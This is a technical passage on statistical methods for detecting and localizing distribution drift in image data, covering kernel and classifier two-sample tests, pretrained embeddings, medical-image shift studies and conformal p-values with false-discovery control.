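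*Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) found the same weakness in simulations with 100 observations in each sample. Tests that used all the components of the kernel did well when only the average had shifted, but lost all their power when the change affected higher moments. Ordinary MMD could detect such changes with a well-chosen bandwidth, but someone monitoring a stream would have to know which bandwidth to choose. Tests that kept only some of the components detected them without this tuning.

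MMD can miss a change that is obvious in every feature. In another of Yan and Zhang's simulations, each point had 50 coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution in one sample and from a Poisson distribution, which takes only whole numbers, in the other. Both distributions had a mean and variance of 1. When the sample size was well below 50^(3/2), or about 350, MMD detected the difference hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. With 100 points in each sample, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect the difference almost every time, because the distributions are visibly different in all 50 coordinates.

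## Do pretrained features and trained classifiers recover the signal?

A test on the whole batch is weak when the direction of the shift is unknown. In the example with 384 numbers per embedding and 250 images in each window, a monitor detected a shift of 0.2 standard deviations 72% of the time when the direction was known, but only 7% of the time when it was unknown. A monitor can look for the direction by reducing each image to a few numbers that are likely to contain the change, or by training a model to distinguish images from the two windows.

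Pretrained features and trained classifiers don't add information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a monitor computes from old images and what it computes from new ones can't exceed the divergence between the images themselves. Reducing the images to features or classifier outputs helps only by discarding noise, and it does harm if it also discards the change.

### Reducing the images first

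The simplest reduction is a random projection, which replaces the 384 numbers for each image with, say, 32 random weighted sums of them. In the example, this lowers the signal from 0.18 to 0.05, because it divides the squared length of the shift by 12 on average but divides the noise in the chi-square total by only √12, or about 3.5.

Principal components analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which images vary most. On CIFAR-10, 32 directions account for about 80% of the variance. PCA works well if the drift lies in one of these directions, but it mostly loses drift in directions where images normally vary little. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It is trained to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction, so an object that covers few pixels, such as a small screw, has little influence on what the network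 keeps.

A reduction that kept the whole shift in ten numbers would raise the power from 7% to 26%. Finding one requires some information about which differences between images matter, and the deployed model already contains some of that information.

### Watching the deployed model's answers

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, propose testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Suppose a factory's model flags 90% of defective parts and 10% of sound ones. When 10% of parts are defective, it flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18% of them. When 20% are defective, it flags 26%. The monitor sees only the flags, but it can work backwards to the share of defective parts:

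(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20.

With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for images of each true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the shares of the classes change, under three conditions. Images within each class must look the same as before, every class in the new window must have occurred in training, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. A model that flagged sound and defective parts equally often would fail the last condition.

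The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a more accurate one gives a stronger signal. If the model flagged 60% of defective parts and 40% of sound ones, the same rise in defects would move the flag rate by two percentage points instead of eight. The test compares only the predictions, so the number of pixels no longer matters. On MNIST's handwritten digits, this test had more power than a kernel test on the images, and almost as much as a test that used the true labels.

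The first condition often fails. The London mammography team monitored the recall rate, which summarizes a model's predictions, but a new scanner changes how images look within each class. The predictions may then shift even though the cancer rate has not risen, or stay the same even though the images have changed.

False alarms are easy to control for this and the other reductions. A reduction fixed without using the time labels treats old and new images alike, so any standard test on the reduced data remains valid. However, the reference window must not contain images used to train the reduction. A classifier tends to be more confident about its training images than about other images from the same distribution, so a monitor that used them as its reference could raise alarms on a stable stream.

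### An early comparison

Rabanser and colleagues, whose experiments showed how hard small and rare changes are to detect, also compared these reductions on MNIST and on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They tested ten kinds of change, including adversarial ones, which are small alterations calculated to fool a classifier. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the current window held between 10 and 10,000 images. PCA, random projections and autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers, while the classifier gave ten probabilities, one per class.

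The table gives the share of changes that each method detected at the 0.05 level, by the number of images in the current window. "Separate tests" are Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction. The kernel tests stop at 1,000 images because they require a lot of computation.

| Reduction | Test | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pixels) | Separate tests | 26% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
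| Random projection | Separate tests | 23% | 34% | 55% | 68% |
| PCA | Separate tests | 30% | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| Classifier's probabilities | Separate tests | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen class | Chi-square | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| None (pixels) | MMD | 22% | 32% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 40% | 45% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained on old against new | Accuracy | 11% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

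The classifier's probabilities worked best, revealing as many changes with 50 images as the pixels did with 500. They had a large advantage, because the classifier had been trained on at least 40,000 labelled images from outside both windows. Using only the predicted class lost most of the benefit, since a drop in confidence from 99% to 60% doesn't change the predicted class.

Some changes hardly affected the classifier's probabilities. The faintest noise triggered an alarm in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images, probably because the classifier was insensitive to it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction can hide a change, since many different images map to the same numbers, but they suspect this is very unlikely unless someone designs the change to escape detection.

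In October 2026, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues) repeated part of the experiment, testing raw pixels, random projections and MMD. Its detection rates differed from the original ones by three to five percentage points on average. It did not test the classifier's probabilities, so the best-performing method still hasn't been checked this way.

The repetition confirms that random projections are weak. When noise affected every image, separate tests on the pixels usually detected it with 50 images, while tests on random projections needed 10,000. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, neither method based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected any, and MMD detected 7%. In the original experiment, tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 83% of adversarial changes across the two collections. This makes sense because such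 changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the classifier's answer.

### What can an embedding hide?

A deployed classifier can distinguish only the classes it was trained on. Embeddings from larger pretrained networks contain more general information. Two widely used networks are DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. A monitor can compute an embedding for each image and run MMD or any other test on the embeddings.

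Much of this training makes a network insensitive to certain changes in an image. DINOv2, for instance, learns to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. If a network ignored brightness completely, dimming from a dirty lens would leave every embedding unchanged, and the monitor could not detect it with any number of images. Partial insensitivity is more likely, but if the network shrinks a shift to a tenth of its size relative to the noise, the monitor needs 100 times as many images to detect it, even along a known direction.

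It is hard to predict which changes a given network's features will miss. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) looks for the fine traces that image generators leave. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much worse than CLIP at this, perhaps because their training suppresses small local differences. But *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) found DINOv2 better than CLIP at a similar task, and suggests that training on captions makes CLIP represent what a picture shows rather than how it looks.

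The second study also found that CLIP did about as well as DINOv2 once the method compared images with text instead of with altered copies of themselves. CLIP's embeddings already contained the information, so a test that misses a change doesn't prove that the information is missing from the embedding.

CLIP also performed poorly in other work on subtle differences. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) tests whether a statistical model of images fits noisy measurements. In its experiment, DINOv2 worked well, while CLIP gave no meaningful result because the images were too similar in content. These results favour DINOv2 for a factory camera that always photographs the same kind of part, but none of these experiments compared two windows of a stream.

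An operator can check an embedding before relying on it by dimming, blurring or rotating half of a set of old images and seeing whether the test detects the change. This works only for changes the operator thinks of. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, make the same objection to all features borrowed from another task. These features can work well, but it is generally hard to know whether they suit the difference between two particular samples.

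### Training a classifier on the two windows

Instead of borrowing features, a monitor can learn them from the windows themselves. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Label the old images 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
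4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

If the distribution hasn't changed, the held-out labels are like coin tosses, so the number a classifier gets right follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With 250 held-out images, it has to get at least 139 right, or 55.6%, for the p-value to be below 0.05. Memorizing the training images doesn't help the classifier on the held-out ones.

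The calculation assumes windows of equal size. If 90% of the images were old, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "old". The calculation also assumes independent images. If a camera photographs each part twice, both photographs have to go into the same set. Otherwise one could be in the training set and the other in the test set, and a classifier could label the second correctly by recognizing the part, even without any drift.

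The classifier can be a neural network that finds complicated differences no standard test looks for. But, as with groups learned from the time labels, every image used for training is lost to the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is the classifier's accuracy minus 1/2, n is the number of held-out images, and z is 1.64 for a test at the 0.05 level. More training images raise ε but leave a smaller n. A simple classifier needs fewer training images, but it may miss a complicated change.

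Even a classifier that finds exactly the right direction loses power this way. In the example with the shift of 0.2, holding out half of the images lowers the power from 72% to 47%, because only 250 of the 500 images count in the test. Measuring accuracy lowers it further, to 33%. As Liu, Xu and colleagues explain, accuracy ignores confidence, so an image classified as new with high confidence counts the same as one classified as new by a narrow margin. For a small shift in normally distributed data, this loses as much information as discarding 36% of the held-out images. Comparing the classifier's average score on old and new images avoids the loss from measuring accuracy.

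A real classifier also has to find the direction of the shift. A natural choice for this kind of shift is the line between the averages of the old and new training images. With 125 of each and 384 numbers per image, those averages differ mostly by chance, and the learned direction captures only about 8% of the length of the shift. The table gives each method's power with 250 images in each window and a significance level of 0.05.

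| Features | How the monitor tests them | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The right direction, known in advance | Averages, all images | 72% |
| The right direction, known in advance | Averages, held-out half | 47% |
| The right direction, known in advance | Accuracy, held-out half | 33% |
| Ten numbers that keep the whole shift | Chi-square, all images | 26% |
| Ten numbers that keep the whole shift | Direction learned from one half, averages on the other | 18% |
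| All 384 numbers | Chi-square, all images | 7% |
| All 384 numbers | Direction learned from one half, averages on the other | 7% |
| 32 random projections | Chi-square, all images | 6% |

Training on the windows doesn't recover the signal here, and it couldn't have, because Ramdas and colleagues' theorem applies to every test, including trained ones. More images help both methods, but the split still reduces power. With 3,300 images per window, the chi-square test reaches 72% power, while the learned direction reaches only 49%. Good features help much more, since they contain information from images outside the two windows.

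This example favours the chi-square test, which is designed for shifts in the average. A trained classifier does better when the averages stay the same and the change is large but complicated, as when the large dark parts and small bright parts swapped brightness.

### Can the monitor avoid the split?

A permutation test can replace the held-out set if the monitor retrains the model for every shuffle. Kim and colleagues' global test fits a regression to all the images, then shuffles the labels, fits the regression again and compares the results. The shuffled models overfit as much as the real one, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for any regression method and any number of images, as long as ties count in the p-value. Kim and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data that differ only in their means, a simple linear version has the same power against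 small shifts as Hotelling's test, which is optimal for that problem when there are few dimensions.

But 999 shuffles require training 1,000 models. This is practical for a linear classifier on precomputed embeddings, but not for a deep network that has to learn from pixels for every new window. Recent tests therefore still split the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026), for example, uses as many images for training as for testing in its main experiments.

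*Conformal C2ST* (2025) makes better use of the held-out images by combining a trained classifier with conformal calibration, which ranks scores against one another instead of counting correct answers. In experiments comparing clean CIFAR-10 photographs with blurred, swirled or noisy ones, it had more power than the usual classifier test for every kind of change. It kept this advantage when the researchers weakened the classifier.

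### Training a kernel for power

Liu, Xu and colleagues train the similarity measure in MMD instead of a classifier. An ordinary Gaussian kernel compares images in the same way everywhere, but a change may be visible only in certain details of certain images. They define the similarity of images x and y as

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that turns an image into features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original images. The number ε, which lies between 0 and 1, gives the original images some weight so that with enough data the test can detect any change, even one that φ ignores.

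Training chooses the network, the bandwidths and ε to maximize the ratio

J = MMD² / σ,

where σ measures the random variation of the MMD² estimate when there is drift. With n held-out images in each window and an alarm threshold r for n times that estimate, the power is about Φ(√n J − r/(√n σ)). As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the kernel with the largest J gives the most power. Maximizing MMD² alone wouldn't work as well, because doubling every similarity would double MMD² without making the test any better.

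The procedure again splits the data, training the kernel on one part and running an ordinary permutation test on the other. The kernel stays fixed during the shuffles, so the test controls the false-alarm rate without retraining. In theory, the training set should grow more slowly than the full dataset. If we ignore constants, the formula gives 210 training images out of 500, but only 2,300 out of 10,000.

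The classifier test is almost a special case of the MMD test with a trained kernel. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both images to one particular window, and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. Training a classifier fixes one way to separate old images from new ones before the held-out set is used, whereas training a kernel fixes only the features, so the test can still combine them in whatever way best separates the held-out images.

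This flexibility helped in experiments that compared real MNIST digits with digits from an image generator. With 200 images of each kind, the trained kernel detected the difference 56% of the time. A classifier test based on average scores detected it 23% of the time, while a classifier test based on accuracy and a Gaussian kernel with a trained bandwidth each detected it 19% of the time. With 400 of each, the trained kernel almost always detected the difference, and the two classifier tests did so 71% and 65% of the time.

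A more realistic comparison used CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect photographs like those in CIFAR-10's test set. Image classifiers do noticeably worse on the new photographs, but an earlier test had found no significant difference between the two sets. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on 1,000 photographs from each set and tested on 1,031. The test using the trained kernel detected a difference 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the test using average scores and 45% for the one using accuracy.

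### How many eye scans reveal a change in patients?

Results on medical images are less favourable to trained kernels. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs of people in California, of the kind doctors there use to look for diabetic eye disease. The reference window contained all kinds of patients, and the current window contained only one group, such as women or people with other eye diseases. This shift could happen if a hospital bought a model tested on a broad population and used it on a narrower one. Such shifts matter because their own model detected between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the patients' ethnicity.

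The table shows how often the classifier test and the kernel test detected the change. Both trained on 1,000 images from each window and then tested on the number shown. The classifier test compared average scores on images of 512 × 512 pixels. The kernel test used images of 96 × 96 pixels because larger ones needed too much memory.

| New window contains only | Classifier, 30 images | Classifier, 100 images | Classifier, 500 images | Kernel, 500 images |
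|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with other eye diseases | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One ethnic group (average) | 63% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 29% | 81% | 100% | 42% |
| Women | 7% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The number of images needed to detect a change depended heavily on the change. Detecting images too poor for a diagnosis, which never occurred in the reference window, took only 100 training images and 50 test images from each window. Detecting a change to only Latin American patients took about 2,000 training images, because images of these patients already made up 69% of the reference window. Detecting a change to only white patients, whose images made up 11%, took 100 training images.

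Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier learned to do so to some extent, but it needed 30,000 training images from each window to detect the change 79% of the time. Checking patient records would have detected the change almost immediately. About 60% of the reference images showed women's eyes, so the probability of seeing six women in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 0.047, if nothing has changed. When an operator knows which attributes might drift and has records of them, testing the records can be far more efficient than testing the images.

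Koch and colleagues also tested the outputs of the model that grades the eye disease. This test worked well for patients with other eye diseases, whose images probably changed the model's predictions, but it missed the change in sex and the change to only Latin American patients. One advantage is that it needs no training images from the new window.

Overall, the classifier test did best, which contradicts Liu, Xu and colleagues' results. The lower resolution doesn't fully explain this, because a classifier on the same small images detected the change in quality 98% of the time with 500 test images. The kernel's training may explain more, because Koch and colleagues maximized MMD² alone after finding no benefit from including σ. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments, leaving out σ lowered the kernel's average power from 76% to 65%.

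When Koch and colleagues replaced the classifier's 50-layer network with a shallow one, its detection rate for the change in quality fell from 100% to 18%. They suspect that classifiers did well mainly because researchers have much more practice training them than training kernels. An operator is therefore probably better off with a well-tested classifier than with a theoretically stronger kernel that is difficult to train.

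### Scoring one image at a time

Many monitoring tools give each new image an out-of-distribution score instead of comparing windows. The score measures how unusual the image is for the deployed model. One common score is based on the probability the model assigns to its most likely class, since a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

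In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared the two approaches on aerial photographs like those a search-and-rescue drone might take. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, to recognize scenes in one collection, then tested it on another collection with the same kinds of scenes. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%.

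Six single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately well, with ROC-AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Catching 95% of the new photographs would also cause false alarms on 83% to 88% of the old ones. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs usually did better as the windows grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the whole distribution of each feature, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 photographs.

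Windows can succeed with such weak scores because averaging reduces the variation in the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a ROC-AUC of 0.73 means that new images score 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on a single image detects the change 22% of the time. The average of 16 scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so a test that compares it with a large reference set detects the change 97% of the time.

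This works so well because every photograph in the window came from the new collection. If only one in ten did, the average score would rise by 0.087 standard deviations, and the test would detect the change 10% of the time with 16 photographs and 17% with 64. The experiment also measures only how many shifted windows raise an alarm, not how often the same tests would raise one on an unchanged stream.

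Better features improve single-image scores too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested how well embeddings separate photographs of unfamiliar classes from familiar ones, including classes that differ only in fine details. On one set of such classes, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar photographs also flagged 17% of the familiar ones with DINOv2 and 30% with CLIP. Networks trained only on ImageNet did much worse. But a new class of object is easier to recognize than a familiar scene photographed by a different camera, so better features might help less with the aerial photographs.

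Even a perfect out-of-distribution score would miss many kinds of drift. In the retinal study, photographs of women's eyes were never unusual, and only their share changed. The same problem affects localization in the factory. A score could flag a steel screw if the model had never seen one, but not if steel screws had only become more common. It would also never flag the brass screws, which belong to the drifted set L because they disappeared.

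## Can conformal prediction find the drifted images?

A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones gives every image a score, and the images with the most extreme scores are the best candidates for drift. But an operator can't choose a cutoff from the scores alone, because an overconfident model may give 0.99 to images that are equally common in both windows. Local tests set the cutoff by checking each group of similar images separately, which leaves few images for each test. Conformal prediction instead ranks an image's score among the scores of other images, and it works with any model. Hinder and colleagues applied it to drift localization in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*.

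### A p-value from ranks

Suppose a model scores how unusual a part looks, and four ordinary parts that were not in its training data score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. A fifth part scores 0.9. If it is ordinary too, the five parts are interchangeable and each had a one in five chance of scoring highest, so the p-value is 0.2. If the fifth part had scored 0.6, two of the five scores, including its own, would be at least that high, and the p-value would be 0.4.

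The four parts are the calibration set. With n calibration items, the conformal p-value is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

It can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a monitor needs at least 19 calibration items to reach 0.05.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this is a permutation test, so it is valid for any model, any distribution and any number of items, as long as the items are interchangeable. A bad model fails to give unusual items high scores, but it doesn't cause extra false alarms.

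Conformal prediction uses these p-values to give each item a set of possible labels. It calculates a p-value for each label, under the hypothesis that the label is right, and keeps the labels whose p-values are above a level α. The set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α. If the model can't distinguish between two labels, the set usually contains both.

### The localization algorithm

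For drift localization, the labels are "old" and "new". A part without a visible screw could come from either window, so its set should contain both labels. A steel screw could only be new. Hinder and colleagues therefore treat an image as drifted if conformal prediction can rule out one of the two labels. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking images at random from both windows together, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some images come up several times, and about 37% never do.
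2. Train a model on the sample to predict the probabilities f(old | x) and f(new | x) that an image x is old or new.
3. Apply the model to the left-out images. These are the calibration set, with old and new images kept separate.
4. For each image x in the sample and each label c, calculate p_c(x) = (1 + number of left-out images k with label c and f(c | x_k) ≤ f(c | x)) / (1 + number of left-out images with label c).
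5. Keep the smaller of p_old(x) and p_new(x).
6. Repeat with new bootstrap samples, and give each image the median of its p-values.

With the 200 photographed parts, each bootstrap leaves out about 74 images, 37 from each window. Suppose the model gives a steel-screw image a probability of 0.04 of being old, and none of the 37 old calibration images has a probability that low. Then p_old is 1/38, or 0.026. For a part without a visible screw, the probability of being old might be 0.48. If 15 of the old calibration images are at or below that value, p_old is 16/38, or 0.42. If p_new is 0.55, the algorithm keeps 0.42. A brass-screw image also gets a small p-value, which rules out "new" instead of "old".

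Some models need more bootstraps than others. On one of the image streams in Hinder and colleagues' experiments, a small neural network stopped improving after about 75 bootstraps, while decision trees kept improving up to about 1,500. For the main comparison, they used only 100 bootstraps, chosen to maximize the minimum number of p-values per image. This gave the trees similar or slightly better results.

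### Why calibration needs few images

A local test has to divide its held-out images among the groups. If a monitor holds out 184 of 500 images, as a bootstrap does on average, each of 20 groups gets about nine. A group that small can't pass the Bonferroni threshold even if all its images come from the same window.

Conformal calibration only has to measure how a single number, the model's score, varies among old images and among new ones. It ranks each image against all 92 left-out images from a window, however many pixels or groups there are. At the 5% point, the error from using only 92 images is typically about two percentage points. All the remaining images can be used to train the model. Hinder and colleagues found that the conformal method performed well even with a calibration set much smaller than the test set of a local method. The model also doesn't have to form groups, so it can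 be a neural network or a tree.

However, a conformal p-value is small only if the image can be dated, and an image can belong to the drifted set L without meeting that condition. In the earlier example with 20 groups of 25 images, the four groups that are 70% new belong to L, and they contain 30 of the 250 old images, or 12%. Even with a perfect model and unlimited calibration data, p_old for an image in these groups would be 0.12, so the monitor would never flag it at the 0.05 level. A local test would flag these groups given enough images. The conformal score can still rank their images above unaffected ones.

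### Results on three image streams

Hinder and colleagues compared their method with four local ones: the kdq-tree, LDD-DIS, model-based localization with decision trees and permutations, and the random-forest heuristic. They ran each experiment 500 times and measured the ROC-AUC.

The first stream uses Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures as raw pixels. The second uses DINOv2 embeddings of photographs from NINCO, which shows things outside ImageNet's classes. In both, each run randomly picks one class that stays, one that disappears and one that replaces it.

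The third stream, Fish-Head, is the experiment with the left-facing and right-facing tench. Hinder and colleagues created it to test a subtler change. They sorted the tench photographs by hand and added others from nine ImageNet classes that stay the same, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. The methods again receive DINOv2 embeddings.

| Stream | Images per window | Drifting images in total | Best method |
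|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60 | 10 | Conformal, neural network |
| NINCO | 60 | 10 | Conformal, neural network |
| Fish-Head | 250 | 98 | Conformal, decision trees |

On the first two streams, conformal prediction beat all four local methods, and Hinder and colleagues consider these streams essentially solved. The third stream, Fish-Head, was much harder. Even with the larger windows, the neural network did only about as well as the older model-based methods. An operator who chose the neural network based on the first two streams would have gained nothing from conformal prediction on Fish-Head.

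With decision trees, the ROC-AUC on Fish-Head was about 0.83. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images would be drifted, and about 54 of the top 98. A random selection of 98 images would include about 19 drifted ones. An inspector following the ranking would find drifted images fairly quickly but would miss many if they stopped after 98.

The difficulty is statistical, and more images would help. The embedding doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because Hinder and colleagues found that flat boundaries can separate the left-facing fish, the right-facing fish and the other images in DINOv2's space. But the monitor has only the labels "old" and "new", and for the 402 unaffected images these labels are random. In 384 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 500 points, however they are labelled. A model can therefore fit the time labels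 perfectly without learning which way the fish face.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Hinder and colleagues say that their method provides formal guarantees. The guarantee for each conformal p-value would hold if the image were interchangeable with the calibration images, but the algorithm computes p-values for the images used to train the model. The model was fitted to these images and their labels but not to the calibration images, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

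The effect depends on the model. A decision tree that fits its training labels perfectly gives every old training image the same score, and so the same p-value, whether or not the image drifted. The trees therefore have to stop splitting before they fit perfectly. Other models can make the p-values much too small. Suppose nothing has changed and each window has 60 embeddings with 384 independent, normally distributed coordinates. A linear model with the smallest possible weights that fit its training labels exactly gives every old training image a score of −1 and every new training image a score of 1. The left-out images score about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so only 2% of them score −1 or lower. In about 60% of bootstraps, none of the roughly 22 new calibration images scores that low, so every old training image gets the smallest possible p-value. The typical p-value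 would therefore be about 0.04 for all 120 images, when it should be around 0.25.

Taking the smaller of the two p-values also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, even for images not used in training. Without drift, p_new is at or below 0.05 for the 5% of images that look oldest, and p_old is at or below 0.05 for the 5% that look newest. Doubling the smaller p-value corrects this, as in any two-sided test.

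Taking the median p-value can double the false-alarm rate again. If each of an image's p-values has a 5% chance of being at or below 0.05, then on average 5% of them are. The median is that low when at least half of them are, which can happen in up to 10% of cases without changing the average. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) points out that a median of p-values is generally valid only after doubling. *Combining individually valid and conditionally i.i.d. P-variables* (Mattner, 2010) shows that this factor can hardly be reduced even when all the p-values come from resampling the same data. For prediction sets, *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) gives the equivalent result that a majority vote among sets with 95% coverage guarantees only 90% coverage. Doubling is the worst case, and in practice the median may well reduce false alarms, because an image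 that looks unusual by chance in one bootstrap may not in the next.

With both factors, a nominal level of 0.05 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, and only for images the model was not trained on.

### Valid on average

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all images with a given label, so it may not hold for each kind of image. Suppose a model recognizes the fish perfectly and gives every left-facing fish a higher probability of being old than any unaffected image. Of 92 old calibration images, about 18 would show such fish. These never have a low p_old, so all the false alarms are on unaffected images. An unaffected image has a p_old below 0.05 if it ranks among the lowest four of 75 unaffected images, which happens 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% on average over all old images. Counting p_new as well, the false-alarm rate for unaffected images is about 11%.

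The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this is little comfort to a company with one expensive calibration set, even if the method works on average across other companies' sets. They give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate across calibration sets. With 92 calibration images and a single label, the rate exceeds 5% for about a third of sets and 7% for about a tenth.

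Bates and colleagues therefore propose adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment is large when there are few calibration images. With 92, it would raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.011 to 0.049.

### Too few images to certify any

A monitor that tests 500 images also has to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags to 5% by comparing the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/500. With 92 calibration images per label, no p-value can be smaller than 1/93, or about 0.011, so the procedure must flag at least 108 images or none. Fish-Head has only 98 drifting images. If the procedure flagged anything, at least ten of the flags would be false, which is at least 9% of them and above the 5% target. Doubling the p-values to correct for the minimum would raise the required number of flags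 to 216.

The problem is worse in the smaller streams. With about 22 calibration images per label, the smallest possible p-value is 0.043, so the procedure can't flag any images unless it flags at least 105 of the 120, and only ten have drifted.

These limits hardly affect how Hinder and colleagues' method ranks the images, so it is better at ranking them than at certifying which ones have drifted. A ranking is enough for an inspector who can look at the photographs and judge, but not for a system that discards images or retrains a model automatically.

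### Certifying images with a larger reference set

Reference images are often easy to get, because a camera that has run for months has already collected thousands. An operator can use them to test separately whether each new image is unlike the old ones. Bates and colleagues train a model on some of the old images to score how unusual an image is, calibrate it on the rest, and compute a conformal p-value for each new image.

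These p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new image looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the expected share of false flags at or below its target. Other methods of combining p-values can fail. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a whole batch contains any outliers, gives false alarms 20.5% of the time at a nominal 5% if there are three new images for each calibration image. (Conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence over time, avoid this dependence by adding each image to the calibration set once it has been tested.)

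The number of calibration images determines the smallest number of new images the procedure can flag, if it flags any. The table is for 250 new images and a 5% target.

| Calibration images | Smallest p-value | Flags needed |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.011 | 54 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 1 |

If half of Fish-Head's 98 drifting images are new, 92 calibration images would be too few even for a perfect score. With 1,000, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could start flagging images after five clear cases. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) proves that no other method can do fundamentally better, because the problem can't be solved beyond a certain boundary and the procedure works up to that boundary.

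A model trained only on old images can't learn how the new ones differ. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a method called AdaDetect. It splits the old images into a training part and a calibration part, then mixes the calibration part with the new images. A classifier learns to distinguish the training part from the mixture. Drifted images occur only in the mixture, so the classifier tends to give them high scores. AdaDetect then ranks each new image's score among the scores of the calibration images.

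The classifier trains on the images it later scores, as in Hinder and colleagues' algorithm. But here the calibration images and the new images have the same training label, so overfitting affects both equally, and unaffected new images remain interchangeable with the calibration images. The guarantee on false flags therefore holds for any classifier.

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on handwritten digits, with 5,000 fours as the reference set and 1,000 new images, of which 100 were nines. They used 4,000 of the fours for training and 1,000 for calibration, and allowed up to 10% of flags to be false. With a convolutional network, a type designed for images, AdaDetect found 93% of the nines, and 9% of its flags were false. A similar network trained only on fours found 3% of them. The choice of classifier mattered just as much. AdaDetect found 52% of the nines with a support vector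 machine, 3% with a random forest and 1% with a standard neural network.

An operator can use the data to choose between classifiers. Marandon and colleagues run each candidate on a practice problem, where it searches the calibration and new images together, and keep the one that flags the most images. The guarantee still holds because the choice treats calibration images and new images alike. The same approach could help with the choice between trees and neural networks, which Fish-Head makes difficult.

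Even with a larger reference set, the guarantee covers only the expected share of false flags. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the actual share in a particular batch can be higher, and proposes bounds on the actual share instead.

Like out-of-distribution scores, these tests flag only new images. To find the brass screws, the monitor would have to swap the windows and calibrate on new images, but few are available soon after a change. If steel screws had merely gone from 10% of parts to 20%, the old distribution would have produced half of the new steel-screw images anyway. A procedure that allows 5% false flags can't flag the steel-screw images, however many images it has.

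### Explaining the flagged images

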